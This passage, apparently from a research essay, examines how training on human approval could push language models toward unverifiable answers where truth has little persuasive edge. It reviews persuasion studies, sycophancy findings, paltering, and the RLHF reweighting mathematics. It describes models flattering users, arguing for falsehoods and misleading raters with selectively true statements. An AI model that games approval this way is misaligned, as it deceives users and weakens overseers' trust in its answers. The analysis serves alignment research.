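# How training on human approval can shift a model toward questions and answers where truth has little persuasive advantage

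## Approval training and the idea of a truth advantage

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. Developers of chat assistants use it because much of what makes an answer good, such as clear explanation or sensible advice, can't be checked against an answer key. People can still pick the better of two answers, and RLHF turns their choices into a training signal.

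People's choices between answers may track the truth closely or hardly at all. A reader can look up a date but cannot easily check a forecast or a claim about a stranger's motives. Training that rewards preferred answers might therefore make answers truer where readers notice errors, and also make the model give more answers of the kind where readers do not notice them. The argument for the second effect has four premises, and each can fail separately.

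### How approval training works

A language model is first trained to predict text. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' book on the later stages of training, gives the example of a model that continues a quiz question with more quiz questions, because those usually follow in its training data. Developers then fine-tune the model on sample answers until it responds to requests. In reinforcement learning, a "policy" is a rule for choosing actions. A language model's policy is the probability it assigns to each possible answer to a prompt. The base policy is the model's policy after this fine-tuning and before any training on approval.

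Raters then read two answers to the same prompt and choose one. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices by giving each answer a score. In the common version, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, only the difference between two scores matters:

P(raters prefer y to y′ on prompt x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t).

Equal scores mean an even chance of winning, and a lead of about 1.39 means an 80% chance.

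In the last step, the model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm raises the probability of answers that score well. A penalty limits how far training moves the model from the base policy. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write β for the balance between the score and the penalty. A larger β means more optimization pressure. The best policy under this trade-off is the base policy reweighted toward high-scoring answers.

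Few of these scores come directly from a person. According to *What Broke & Why*, preference training more often gets them from a small network trained to predict human taste. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, used an existing reward model and collected no new human labels. "Approval" therefore has to cover both a person's rating and a reward model's prediction of it.

Developers also no longer rely on RLHF alone. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks the outcome, for instance by comparing a mathematical answer with the known one or running tests on code. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) explains that this method suits tasks that are easy to verify but does not extend to others. NVIDIA's training of *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) combines both methods. The primary reinforcement-learning stage used verifiable rewards across 21 environments, from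 mathematics to tool use. NVIDIA also trained a reward model on human preference data, including some newly collected comparisons, used it throughout that stage, and then ran a separate stage of RLHF alone at the end. For the larger model in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), it put a specialised chat model through several rounds of RLHF and distilled the result into the final system.

Human preference is now one of several training signals, but it still matters. It mainly shapes how models handle open-ended conversation, where programs are least able to check whether a claim is true.

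### Approval, belief and correctness

A claim is correct if it matches the world. Belief is what a reader comes to think after reading the claim, and approval is the rating or preference the reader gives it. Because correctness, belief and approval often occur together, it is easy to treat evidence about one as evidence about another.

When raters compare answers, the one they approve of may not be the correct one. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) describe a preference label as a record of a comparative judgment made in a particular situation, not a direct measurement of quality. They hypothesize that tired or distressed raters may reward different things, but have not yet tested this. Whether or not that hypothesis holds, a rater who picks the clearer of two answers has done the job properly, even if that answer is wrong and the rater had no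 way to know.

Approval can also come without belief. Shapira and his co-authors suggest that a rater may favour the answer that feels more supportive of the user, even when the rater does not share the user's opinion. People can also accept an answer from a chatbot they rate poorly. In an experiment by Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, students answered 30 questions on science, logic and probability and then discussed five of them with a chatbot, learning the correct answer after each conversation. For one group, the chatbot argued for the wrong answer in each of the first four conversations. On the fifth question, about which the students had been unsure, 61% of this group still adopted the chatbot's answer, against about 40% that the researchers would expect from chance switching. Yet these students afterwards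 rated their likelihood of following its advice in real life at 2.5 out of 7, compared with 4.1 for a chatbot that had been right four times.

Those marks were for an advisor after a whole session, whereas RLHF raters usually judge single answers, so we can't use the experiment to estimate how wide the gap is in training data. It does show that people can adopt an answer from a source they rate badly. This matters because persuasion experiments measure belief, while RLHF rewards approval. Applying persuasion results to RLHF requires assuming that whatever leads readers to adopt an answer also leads raters to prefer it. That assumption is reasonable for a rater who judges only accuracy, but weaker for one who also weighs tone and effort, or who sees two answers side by side and notices that they disagree.

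### The truth advantage and the mix of answers

An answer form is the kind of claim an answer makes, whether precise and checkable, unverifiable, vague, or dense with detail. For a given question and answer form, the truth advantage is the approval rate of true answers minus the approval rate of false ones. If raters approve 80% of the true answers and 50% of the false ones, the truth advantage is 30 percentage points. In persuasion experiments, the share of people who adopt the answer replaces the approval rate. In pairwise data, the approval rate can be the share of comparisons an answer wins against a fixed alternative.

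Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model answers in two forms.

| Answer form | Approval when true | Approval when false | Truth advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable | 80% | 50% | 30 points |
| Unverifiable | 78% | 74% | 4 points |

If half of the answers are unverifiable, the average truth advantage is 17 points. If that share rises to 80%, the average falls to about 9, even though each rater would still give every answer the same verdict. Any single figure for how well people tell truth from falsehood is an average over a particular mix of questions and forms, and it may not hold for the mix that a trained model produces.

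This change in the mix is "drift", a change during training in the share of answers, or of questions, of each kind. A model can also become more convincing within one form, which is easy to confuse with drift because it can have the same effect on the average. If the mix stays at half and half but the model learns to write false checkable answers that win approval 66% of the time instead of 50%, the truth advantage for checkable answers drops to 14 points and the average again comes to 9. In that case the figures in the table have changed, and the remedy would be to help raters find errors in checkable answers. Drift leaves those figures as they were and changes only the shares, so better checking of the checkable answers would miss most of the problem.

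Whether a false answer has become more convincing or has drifted into another category depends on how finely the answers are sorted. If it gains approval by adding plausible detail, it has become more convincing when all checkable answers share one category, but has drifted when answers dense with detail have their own. Researchers studying drift therefore have to fix their categories before they examine the trained model.

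### The argument for drift

The argument that approval training causes drift toward answers with a small truth advantage has these premises:

1. The truth advantage differs between questions and between answer forms.
2. The policy can move between them.
3. Where the truth advantage is small, approval is at least as high as the policy would get from a checkable answer.
4. Nothing else in training holds the mix fixed.

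Testing premise 1 requires only raters and true and false answers in each form, not a training run. Some evidence already supports the premise for belief, since Jones and colleagues found a truth advantage mainly among people who were confident of their initial answer, and none for bare hints without an argument. The premise would be false if the gap in approval between true and false answers were about the same for every kind of question and answer. The mix of questions and answers might still change, but this would not affect the average truth advantage.

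Premise 2 is more plausible for forms of answer than for questions. A model can answer most open questions precisely or vaguely, and RLHF only has to make one of these more frequent, provided the model produces both at the start. Shapira and colleagues show that when the base policy almost always gives one kind of answer to a prompt, optimization has almost nothing to amplify. The developer, however, normally chooses the questions. The last stage of *Rufus-Air* ran on a fixed set of 75,815 prompts. Raters also compare answers to the same prompt, so their choices alone cannot establish that one prompt deserves higher scores than another. A policy in this setting cannot leave a hard prompt for an easy one, but it can still answer the easier part of a broad prompt or steer a longer conversation. The premise would be undermined if a model kept the same forms under rising optimization pressure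 even though another form it could produce scored higher.

Premise 3 does not follow from the first, though people tend to skip it, perhaps because it seems to. A small truth advantage means that raters approve true and false answers at similar rates, and both rates may be low. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time on both checkable and unverifiable answers. With the numbers in the table, raters approve 68% of its checkable answers and about 76% of its unverifiable ones, so training would favour the unverifiable ones. Now suppose raters are stricter about claims without support and approve 60% of the true ones and 56% of the false ones. The truth advantage is still 4 points, but raters approve only 58% of the unverifiable answers, so training would favour the checkable ones.

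The incentive to give unverifiable answers also depends on the model's accuracy. With the original table, checkable answers become the better choice once the model is right more than about 92% of the time. On this reasoning, the incentive should be strongest on questions the model often gets wrong, and weaker for a more capable model on any given question. It disappears where raters mark down unverifiable or vague answers by more than the model loses through its errors on checkable ones.

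Reward models give some indication of how often reward favours an untrue answer, though the evidence concerns a different choice, between agreeing with a user's mistake and correcting it. Shapira and colleagues added a false belief or an unfounded challenge from the user to factual questions, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers for each, and scored them with public reward models. Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts, while correction was favoured on the majority. If unverifiable answers behave similarly, which should not be assumed, the model would drift in different directions on different prompts, and the overall direction would have to be measured.

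Read literally, premise 4 is false of current systems. The penalty for moving away from the base policy slows every change in the mix, but does not remove the incentive. *Rufus-Air* also penalises length, which directly discourages answers padded with detail. NVIDIA trained one of the specialist models behind *Nemotron 3 Ultra* to abstain when uncertain instead of guessing, deliberately moving the mix toward a form of answer that approval alone might not have favoured. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, notes that production teams repeatedly update their preference data, prompts and reward models, and a team that notices its model becoming evasive can collect comparisons that penalise evasion.

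A weaker version of the premise is easier to defend, namely that these other forces are not strong enough, or not aimed at the right thing, to offset the pull of approval. Their strength can change quickly, as happened at OpenAI. On 25 April 2025 the company released an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably more sycophantic, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), and three days later it began to withdraw the update. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In a passage quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, OpenAI wrote that its changes had weakened the influence of its primary reward signal. This is one company's diagnosis of one release, and it concerns flattery and validation more than unverifiable claims. Still, it describes a shift in the kind of answer a model gives after a change in the balance of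 rewards. Refuting even the weaker version would require raising the pressure for approval in an otherwise normal training process and finding that the share of each answer form stayed the same.

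## When true claims persuade better than false ones

Premise 1 of the argument for drift holds that the truth advantage differs between questions and between answer forms. Persuasion experiments test this most directly. In a typical experiment, a person or a language model argues for an answer that may be right or wrong, and researchers record whether the listener adopts it. Right answers had an advantage of nearly 50 percentage points in one such experiment and none in others. The experiments differ most in what the listener already knew and what evidence they could see.

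### Debates over a text the judge has not read

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael and colleagues (2023) asked people to debate hard reading-comprehension questions. The debaters could read the story, but the judge saw only their arguments and short quotations from it. The quotations were verbatim, so a debater could choose a misleading passage but could not invent one. The judge then assigned a probability to each of two answers. Judges reached the right answer 84% of the time when two debaters defended opposite answers, and 74% of the time when a single "consultant" argued for one answer, which was correct half of the time.

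If right and wrong answers are equally common, a judge's accuracy follows directly from the truth advantage:

accuracy = 50% + (truth advantage ÷ 2)

A judge who accepts true and false answers equally often scores 50%. The judges' 74% score with consultants therefore corresponds to a truth advantage of 48 percentage points, even though nobody argued the other side.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues (2024) had language models debate questions about a story. Because models can invent quotations, a program compared each quotation with the story and marked exact matches as verified. Human judges who had not read the story chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without one. Judges also became more accurate when the researchers optimised the debaters for persuasiveness. But Jones and colleagues point out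 that when models in this study argued without an opponent, the better persuaders had a weaker truth advantage.

RLHF usually lacks both safeguards. A rater may see two answers side by side, but both can come from the same model and share an error, and nobody verifies the quotations. Later experiments came closer to these conditions by dropping the hidden text and the verified quotations, and by asking about matters on which listeners already had an opinion.

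### Questions with right answers

Jones and colleagues made their 30 two-option questions hard enough that a trial group scored only 47%. One question was whether the Earth, shrunk to the size of a billiard ball, would be smoother than the ball. The students who met a chatbot that was wrong four times in a row were in the first of four experiments, which together had 934 listeners. In the first three, GPT-4.5 argued for whichever answer the researchers assigned and was allowed to make things up. In the fourth, the advisor was either GPT-5 or another participant with the same instructions.

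An advisor that is usually right also builds a good record over a session, and listeners may be responding to that record instead of the argument. To separate the two, the researchers pooled only the first conversation of each session, when the advisor had no record, and those last conversations in which they had varied truth independently of the record. They kept only cases where the listener had initially disagreed with the advisor. In the 677 such conversations with a model, listeners adopted its answer 81% of the time when it was right and 71% when it was wrong. By the formula above, listeners would be correct 55% of the time if the model argued for the right answer in half of the conversations.

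The ten-point average truth advantage varied widely with listeners' confidence, which they had rated from 0 (a pure guess) to 100 (certain). In the fitted model, the advantage was about 1 point for listeners at 50 and about 17 points for those at 90. This difference came mainly from listeners who had started with the correct answer. As their confidence rose from 50 to 90, the predicted chance of talking them out of it fell from 82% to 60%. For listeners who had started with the wrong answer, the chance of changing their minds fell only from 83% to 77%.

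Every question had two options and every listener in this analysis disagreed with the advisor, so a model arguing for the truth always faced someone who was wrong, and a model arguing for a falsehood always faced someone who was right. The analysis therefore measures how much harder it is to mislead people who are right than to correct people who are wrong. Knowledge would explain the pattern, since someone who understands why an answer is correct can find the flaw in an argument against it, unlike someone who guessed correctly. But confidence is a poor sign of knowledge, as 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. Listeners who enjoyed effortful thinking were harder to persuade, but those who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability were not. Willingness to work through the argument may matter as much as knowing the subject. Confidence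 that comes from political allegiance may behave differently.

Participants were at least 90% confident in only 21% of their initial answers, and people presumably ask chatbots mostly about things they are unsure of. If raters are similarly unsure about the answers they compare, they will make many of their judgments at confidence levels where this experiment found almost no persuasive advantage for truth.

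The pooled analysis was exploratory, meaning the researchers had not committed to it before collecting the data. The tests they registered in advance gave less clear-cut results.

| Conversations | Success when arguing for truth | Success when arguing for falsehood | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, last conversation, unsure listeners (experiment 1) | 76% | 82% | Registered in advance; not significant |
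| Model, last conversation, mostly confident listeners (experiment 4) | 78% | 63% | Registered in advance; just short of significance |
| Human, last conversation, mostly confident listeners (experiment 4) | 65% | 33% | Registered in advance; significant |
| Model, first conversation (experiments 1 and 2) | 84% | 57% | Exploratory; significant |
| Model, first and last conversations (all four experiments) | 81% | 71% | Exploratory; significant |
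| Bare hint without feedback (experiment 3) | 25% | 32% | Exploratory; no advantage |

The bare hints in the last row named an answer as correct without giving reasons. In full conversations under the same conditions, success was 81% for true answers and 48% for false ones. This contrast is weaker evidence than it looks because each advisor in this part of the experiment was either always right or always wrong, so the effect of truth again can't be separated from the effect of track record. In the first conversations, before any record existed, the figures were 65% and 59%, a difference that could easily be chance. Hints also lack both an argument and a chance to reply, and the comparison can't show which of these matters.

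In the fourth experiment, human advisors had a truth advantage of 32 points and GPT-5 had one of 15. The difference was not significant (p = 0.27), so it does not establish that models defend falsehoods better than people do. There is still some reason to expect a difference, because people seem to do badly when they defend something they believe to be false. Each human advisor had answered the questions before the researchers assigned a side. When advisors had to argue against their own answer, they succeeded 74% of the time if the assigned answer was true and 26% of the time if it was false. When they argued for their own answer, the figures were 56% and 43%. Part of the human truth advantage may therefore come from how advisors argue rather than how listeners judge.

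Jones and colleagues raise a related problem for models. The true answer was also the answer the model would have given without an assigned side, so models may simply argue better for whatever answer they would give anyway. If so, a model would argue just as well for false things it had learned, and listeners would have no protection against those mistakes. This matters for RLHF, where many false answers are mistakes the model has learned. The human data are somewhat reassuring, because advisors who argued for the truth did as well when they had first got the question wrong (57%) as when they had got it right (55%).

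Models also sometimes gave up partway through defending a wrong answer. They did so in 8% of such conversations across the experiments, but in only one of the 1,467 in which they defended a right answer. Nearly half of the concessions were on one question, about a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day, where the wrong answer is very hard to defend coherently. Leaving out the 12 concessions in the pooled data brought the overall truth advantage just below statistical significance but strengthened its link with confidence. The evidence that the advantage depends on the listener is therefore stronger than the evidence for the ten-point average.

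### Quizzes with paid persuaders

Listeners in these experiments earned nothing for a correct answer. By contrast, *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues, May 2025) reports an experiment in which both listeners and human persuaders could earn money. Quiz takers answered ten two-choice questions, ranging from trivia to forecasts, and were paid for accuracy. They chatted about each question with either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another participant, who argued for an answer randomly assigned to be right or wrong. Human persuaders earned money whenever the quiz taker chose that answer. A control group of 180 people took the quiz alone. A later revision of the paper, *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2026), reports this experiment and a follow-up.

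Quiz takers followed Claude 89% of the time when it argued for the right answer and 46% of the time when it argued for the wrong one. For human persuaders the figures were 85% and 35%. These gaps of 43 and 50 points are far larger than the ten-point truth advantage for models in the pooled analysis, but they partly reflect how often people chose the right answer without any persuasion. People working alone chose it 70% of the time, 40 points more often than the wrong one.

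A persuader who argued for the truth half of the time left people roughly as accurate as they would have been alone. People answered 82% of questions correctly when Claude argued for the truth and 55% when it argued for a falsehood, an average of about 69%. With human persuaders, the figures were 78% and 62%, an average of about 70%.

Despite that balance, true arguments were more effective than false ones at changing minds. Truthful persuaders could improve only the 30% of answers that would otherwise have been wrong, while deceptive ones could spoil the 70% that would have been right. On net, Claude corrected about 41% of the wrong answers and spoiled about 22% of the right ones, while human persuaders corrected about 26% and spoiled about 11%. Jones and colleagues also found that people were easier to correct than to mislead, although the quiz takers here were swayed much less than the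 people in those experiments, perhaps because the quiz takers had money at stake.

Counting changes of mind in this way is the right test of whether argument itself favours the truth. In RLHF, however, a rater's verdict depends on both the answer's argument and what the rater already knew. The training signal therefore reflects the overall gap between right and wrong answers, which should shrink on questions raters know less about. There is a sign of this in the quiz, where the gap in how often people followed human persuaders' right and wrong advice was about 62 points without the forecasting questions and 50 points with them.

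Persuasive skill also seems to help false claims more than true ones. Claude outperformed paid human persuaders by 3.5 points when both argued for right answers and by 10.3 points when both argued for wrong ones. In the follow-up, DeepSeek v3 did no better than the earlier human persuaders with right answers but significantly better with wrong ones. This may be partly because people already followed truthful advice nearly 90% of the time, which left little room for improvement. An exploratory analysis of the chats linked some of Claude's lead to its use of words such as "completely" and "totally", which a persuader can use as easily for a wrong answer as for a right one.

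Claude's influence fell by about 1.6 points per question over the quiz when it argued for wrong answers, but did not decline significantly when it argued for right ones. DeepSeek showed a similar pattern, while human persuaders' influence did not decline in either case. Liu and colleagues suggest that quiz takers who caught a model arguing for a wrong answer began to discount what it told them. Jones and colleagues, however, found that without feedback, listeners trusted a chatbot just as much after four wrong arguments as after four right ones. The quiz was longer and paid for accuracy, which might explain the difference. Nobody has tested whether professional raters, who see many answers from one model, become more discerning in the same way.

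### Written messages and news items

Truth can have a persuasive advantage even without a conversation. In *Truth over falsehood*, Fay, Ransom and colleagues (2025) ran four experiments with 4,607 people, using messages written by humans and language models. Two experiments used messages meant to persuade, and two used messages meant to attract attention. Messages intended to be truthful were more persuasive and more likely to be shared than messages designed to be false.

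Fay and colleagues' results support the idea that truth helps, but they compared messages meant to be true with messages meant to be false. The writer of a deliberately false message has to invent material, much like the human advisors who did badly when they defended answers they thought were wrong. A model that repeats a falsehood from its training data doesn't have to invent anything, so it lacks that handicap. Fay and colleagues also found that persuasion depended mainly on whether a message seemed true, so truth's advantage depends on how well readers' impressions match the facts. Sharing depended more on positive emotion and social engagement. If approval does too, it may reward truth less consistently than belief does. PsyPost's *New research suggests truth has a natural competitive edge over misinformation* adds that the participants were mostly from Western, educated backgrounds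 and that the experiments did not examine repetition or the credibility of the source.

People can tell truth from falsehood even when nobody is trying to persuade them. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) combined 67 articles with 194,438 participants in 40 countries. People rated true news as more accurate than false news by 1.12 standard deviations. If the ratings followed bell curves of equal width, a randomly chosen true item would be rated as more accurate than a randomly chosen false one about 79% of the time.

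News items and bare hints are both claims that the reader can't question, so the choice of material probably explains much of the difference between the two results. The meta-analysis used false news stories that fact-checkers had rejected, and many such stories conflict with what readers know about the world. Jones and colleagues deliberately chose questions on which people do about as well as chance. True bare claims can therefore persuade better than false ones when the reader has relevant background knowledge, but may have no advantage when the reader has nothing to compare them with.

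Pfänder and Altay also found that people were better at rejecting false news than at accepting true news. This skepticism matters for premise 3 because raters who are equally skeptical of unsupported claims would reward the model less for making them.

### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were uncertain about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. A language model then argued for or against the theory, and participants rated their belief again. An automated fact-check classed 91% of the theories as false, so arguing against a theory usually meant arguing for the truth.

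For the first study, the researchers removed nearly all of GPT-4o's safeguards. Belief rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against it. In the second study, which used the standard GPT-4o, belief rose by 11.9 points and fell by 12.9. The rise and fall did not differ significantly in size in either study. This matches the near-zero advantage that truth had with less confident listeners in the reasoning questions, although the subject matter and the measure of belief were different.

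The averages don't show how often people changed their beliefs by a large amount. In the first study, 16% of those who heard arguments against their theory moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for it. Truthful arguments more often changed people's minds completely, while misleading ones more often strengthened their belief slightly. An approval signal that records only which of two answers won would not capture this difference.

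After the model had argued for a theory, the researchers told participants that it had misled them, and a second conversation corrected its false claims. In the first study, belief then dropped by 19 points, to below its starting level. The same people who had accepted invented evidence thus also responded to good evidence. However, the correction came last and with an admission of deception, whereas a rater comparing two answers gets no later correction and isn't told that either answer is deceptive.

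#### When the model may use only true statements

In the third study, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Among checkable claims in favour of the theories, the share that were plainly false fell from 23% in the second study to 6%. Arguments against the theories still lowered belief by 11 points, but arguments in favour now raised it by only 4.6, so the instruction had created a truth advantage of about 6 points where there had been none.

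Part of the change came from the model dropping its assigned side. In 15% of the conversations in which it was supposed to promote a theory, it did not, and it often argued against the theory while presenting accurate information. Those conversations lowered belief by 14 points. When the researchers compared only conversations in which the model would have argued for either side, the gap between the two directions halved to about 3 points. The model had less material for the false side, and listeners were no better at spotting falsehoods.

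Some of the remaining influence came from paltering, which means misleading someone with statements that are each true. A model can stress a suspicious detail, leave out context, or place two facts side by side so that they imply something false. Even in the most accurate quarter of these conversations, belief in the theory rose by about 5 points. Persuaders rarely palter when they are free to lie. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, only 1.4% of conversations contained misleading statements without false ones. Paltering may therefore become common only after someone discourages outright lies, for instance by checking individual claims.

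The fourth study used newer models with their ordinary safeguards and allowed them to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points when they argued for a theory. GPT-5.2 mostly refused or argued against it, and belief fell by 14 points. The truth advantage depends on the model as well as the audience, so it can be large for one model and absent for another even when their listeners are equally easy to mislead. Training could also remove the advantage if approval rewarded false arguments that a model currently declines to make.

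#### Ratings and public posts

Participants in this research also rated the model, and these ratings are the nearest equivalent to approval in the persuasion experiments. In the first study, they rated arguments for a theory as stronger than arguments against it (4.1 versus 3.8 out of 5), and as more informative and more collaborative. The second study gave a similar result. Across all four studies, however, a combined rating was 0.23 standard deviations higher for the model that argued against the theories, counting only conversations in which the model took its assigned side. The paper's abstract mentions only the higher ratings for arguments in favour of the theories.

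Participants therefore approved more of the false side with some models, but more of the true side overall. They had chosen theories they found partly credible, so a model that argued for a theory was also partly agreeing with them, and its better ratings in the first two studies may reflect that agreement. The ratings also apply to whole conversations. Still, they suggest that people can approve more of the false side even when both sides change belief by about the same amount.

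Participants in the fourth study also wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it. After arguments against the theory, the share who would publish a post supporting it fell by 24 percentage points, and the share who would publish one opposing it rose by 22. After arguments for the theory from Claude, Gemini or Grok, the share who would publish a supporting post rose by only 4 to 9 points, and none of these increases was significant. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they say in public. Raters might show the same caution if they have to justify their choices, but they have less reason to if they only click on the better answer.

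### What makes a truthful argument work

*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) examined what people respond to in an argument, which matters if unsure listeners accept false arguments as readily as true ones. In two experiments, 2,193 American adults each described a conspiracy theory and rated their belief in it at 50 or more out of 100. A language model then argued against the theory, and the researchers changed one feature of the conversation at a time.

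The researchers told some participants in advance that the AI would try to change their minds. For others, they presented the exchange as a debate, asked the model to inform instead of persuade, or roughly halved the length of its replies. In the second experiment, some participants read a single message tailored to their belief instead of having a conversation. Belief in the theory still fell in all of these conditions. The reduction was substantially smaller only when the researchers told the model to persuade without evidence or reasoning, although the model still told participants that the theory was false. In later analyses of the model's replies and participants' own explanations, larger changes of belief were associated with factual argument, not with rapport, storytelling or empathy.

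The bare hints lacked both reasons and dialogue, and the success of the single message helps separate the effects of the two. Readers changed their minds without any chance to reply, so reasons are probably more important than dialogue. That makes the findings easier to apply to RLHF, where raters often judge a written answer that they can't question.

The model in these experiments always argued against a conspiracy theory, so the experiments can show what makes a correction work but not whether a false argument would work as well. The earlier conspiracy studies suggest that it often would, because invented facts moved unsure people about as far as real ones. Readers seem to respond to what looks like relevant evidence. This favours the truth when real evidence is easier to produce than convincing fake evidence, or when readers can tell the two apart. Both conditions are less likely to hold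 when a language model can easily invent specific, fluent evidence. Instructing the model to use only true statements makes fake evidence harder to produce, and verified quotations help readers recognise real evidence.

### The conditions compared

The evidence for premise 1 is stronger for belief than for approval, and stronger for differences between listeners and questions than for differences between answer forms. Most comparisons in the table are between separate experiments that also differed in their questions, participants and measures.

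| Condition | Where the truth advantage appears larger | Main evidence | How well supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listener's knowledge | Listeners who are confident and correct, or questions on which people do well unaided | About 1 point at 50% confidence and 17 at 90% (Jones and colleagues); no consistent advantage among people unsure about a conspiracy theory (Costello and colleagues) | Fairly well for belief. Two different designs agree, but the analysis by confidence was exploratory and confidence is only a rough measure of knowledge. |
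| Exchange or bare assertion | Reasoned arguments, compared with bare hints | No advantage for hints (Jones and colleagues); a single reasoned message also reduces false beliefs (Costello and colleagues) | Weakly. Reasons may matter more than exchange, and people can judge bare news items fairly well (Pfänder and Altay). |
| Access to evidence | Judges who see verified quotations, or listeners who later receive corrections | High accuracy in the debate studies by Michael and Khan; corrections that reversed false beliefs (Costello and colleagues) | Moderately. Advantages are large where evidence is verified, but these comparisons do not isolate verification from the other differences. |
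| Persuader's skill | Less skilled persuaders who argue without an opponent | Claude's lead over paid humans was larger for wrong answers than for right ones (Liu and colleagues) | Tentatively. A ceiling effect may contribute, the human–model difference in Jones and colleagues was not significant, and skill helped judges in Khan's two-sided debates. |

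## How optimization moves a model from one kind of answer to another

In the persuasion experiments, researchers chose the arguments and measured how people responded, whereas training changes which answers the model gives. If training optimizes hard enough for approval, a small difference in approval between two kinds of answer can move the model far toward the one with higher approval. The mathematics of RLHF lets us calculate how far.

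### The trained policy as a reweighted base policy

For each prompt x, RLHF looks for the policy π that maximizes

E_π[r(x, y)] − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π_base)

Here E_π[r(x, y)] is the average reward of the policy's answers y, and the KL term is the penalty for moving away from the base policy. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y|x) / π_base(y|x)) over the answers that π gives. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as π favours answers that the base policy rarely gives. A large β gives the penalty little weight. Some papers use β the other way round. In *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026), for example, β multiplies the penalty, so a large value means weak pressure to increase the reward.

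The best policy has an exact formula:

π_β(y|x) = π_base(y|x) · e^(βr(x, y)) / Z, where Z = E_base[e^(βr(x, y))]

Training multiplies each answer's base probability by a weight that grows exponentially with its reward, then divides by Z, the average weight, so that the probabilities add up to one. If one answer scores 0.1 more than another and β is 10, training multiplies the ratio of its probability to the other's by e, or about 2.7. Only differences in reward between answers to the same prompt matter, because adding the same amount to every answer's reward multiplies each weight and Z by the same factor, which cancels.

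To see why no other policy does better, solve the formula for r and substitute the result into the objective. For any policy π, the objective becomes

(1/β) · log Z − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π_β)

The log Z term is the same for every policy, and the KL term is zero only when π equals π_β. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) uses this to show that any other policy loses KL(π ‖ π_β) / β relative to π_β.

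Physicists know this formula as the Boltzmann distribution, and control theorists derived it for their own problems in the 2000s. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

### How a feature becomes more or less common

Let g(x, y) be 1 if an answer has some feature and 0 if it does not. The average of g under a policy is then the share of its answers with that feature. Under the trained policy, this share is E_base[g · e^(βr)] / Z. Subtracting the share under the base policy gives

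change in share = (E_base[g · e^(βr)] − E_base[g] · E_base[e^(βr)]) / Z = Cov_base(g, e^(βr)) / Z

This is the first theorem of Shapira and colleagues. A feature becomes more common when answers that have it tend to carry larger weights, and the covariance measures that tendency. The right-hand side depends only on the base policy and the reward, so a developer can predict the change without training, by sampling answers from the base policy and scoring them. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) approximates trained policies this way, reweighting 8,192 sampled answers for each prompt.

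Biologists describe natural selection with an equation of the same form. *The Price equation program* (2018) explains that the change in a type's frequency equals the covariance between being that type and relative fitness. In RLHF, an answer's weight divided by Z takes the place of relative fitness. Reweighting, like selection without mutation, can only change the frequencies of existing answers.

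Shapira and colleagues apply the theorem to sycophancy, so their g marks answers that endorse a user's false belief. The theorem holds for any bounded feature, so g can also mark answers that the rater cannot verify, though their paper neither makes nor tests this application. Applied this way, the theorem implies that unverifiable answers become more common on a prompt exactly when their average weight exceeds that of checkable answers, and truth affects this outcome only through the reward.

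For a feature that an answer either has or lacks, the covariance splits into simpler parts:

change in share = p(1 − p) · (m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here p is the feature's share in the base policy, m₁ is the average weight of answers with the feature, and m₀ is the average weight of answers without it. The factor p(1 − p) is largest when p is one half and close to zero when the feature is nearly absent or nearly universal. Suppose every unverifiable answer scores 0.052 more than every checkable one, and β is 5. An unverifiable share of 30% then rises to 36%, but a share of 1% rises only to 1.3%, and a share of 99% only to 99.2%. A larger β can make even a rare feature much more common. At β = 50, the same score difference raises the 1% share to 12%.

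When β is small, e^(βr) is close to 1 + βr, and the change in share is approximately

β · p(1 − p) · (mean reward with the feature − mean reward without it)

The second theorem of Shapira and colleagues follows from this approximation. If the covariance between the feature and the reward is positive on average across prompts, the feature becomes more common under sufficiently weak pressure. The theorem does not cover stronger pressure, because large values of β give most of the weight to the highest-scoring answers and the mean matters less. Shapira and colleagues also show that, at any β, the feature's share changes at a rate equal to the covariance between the feature and the reward under the policy at that β. A feature can therefore spread at first and later decline.

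### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. The base policy gives checkable answers 70% of the time and unverifiable answers the other 30%. Sixty percent of the answers of each kind are true. The reward is the approval rate, written as a fraction.

| Answer form | Base share | Approval when true | Approval when false | Truth advantage | Mean approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable | 70% | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
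| Unverifiable | 30% | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.712 |

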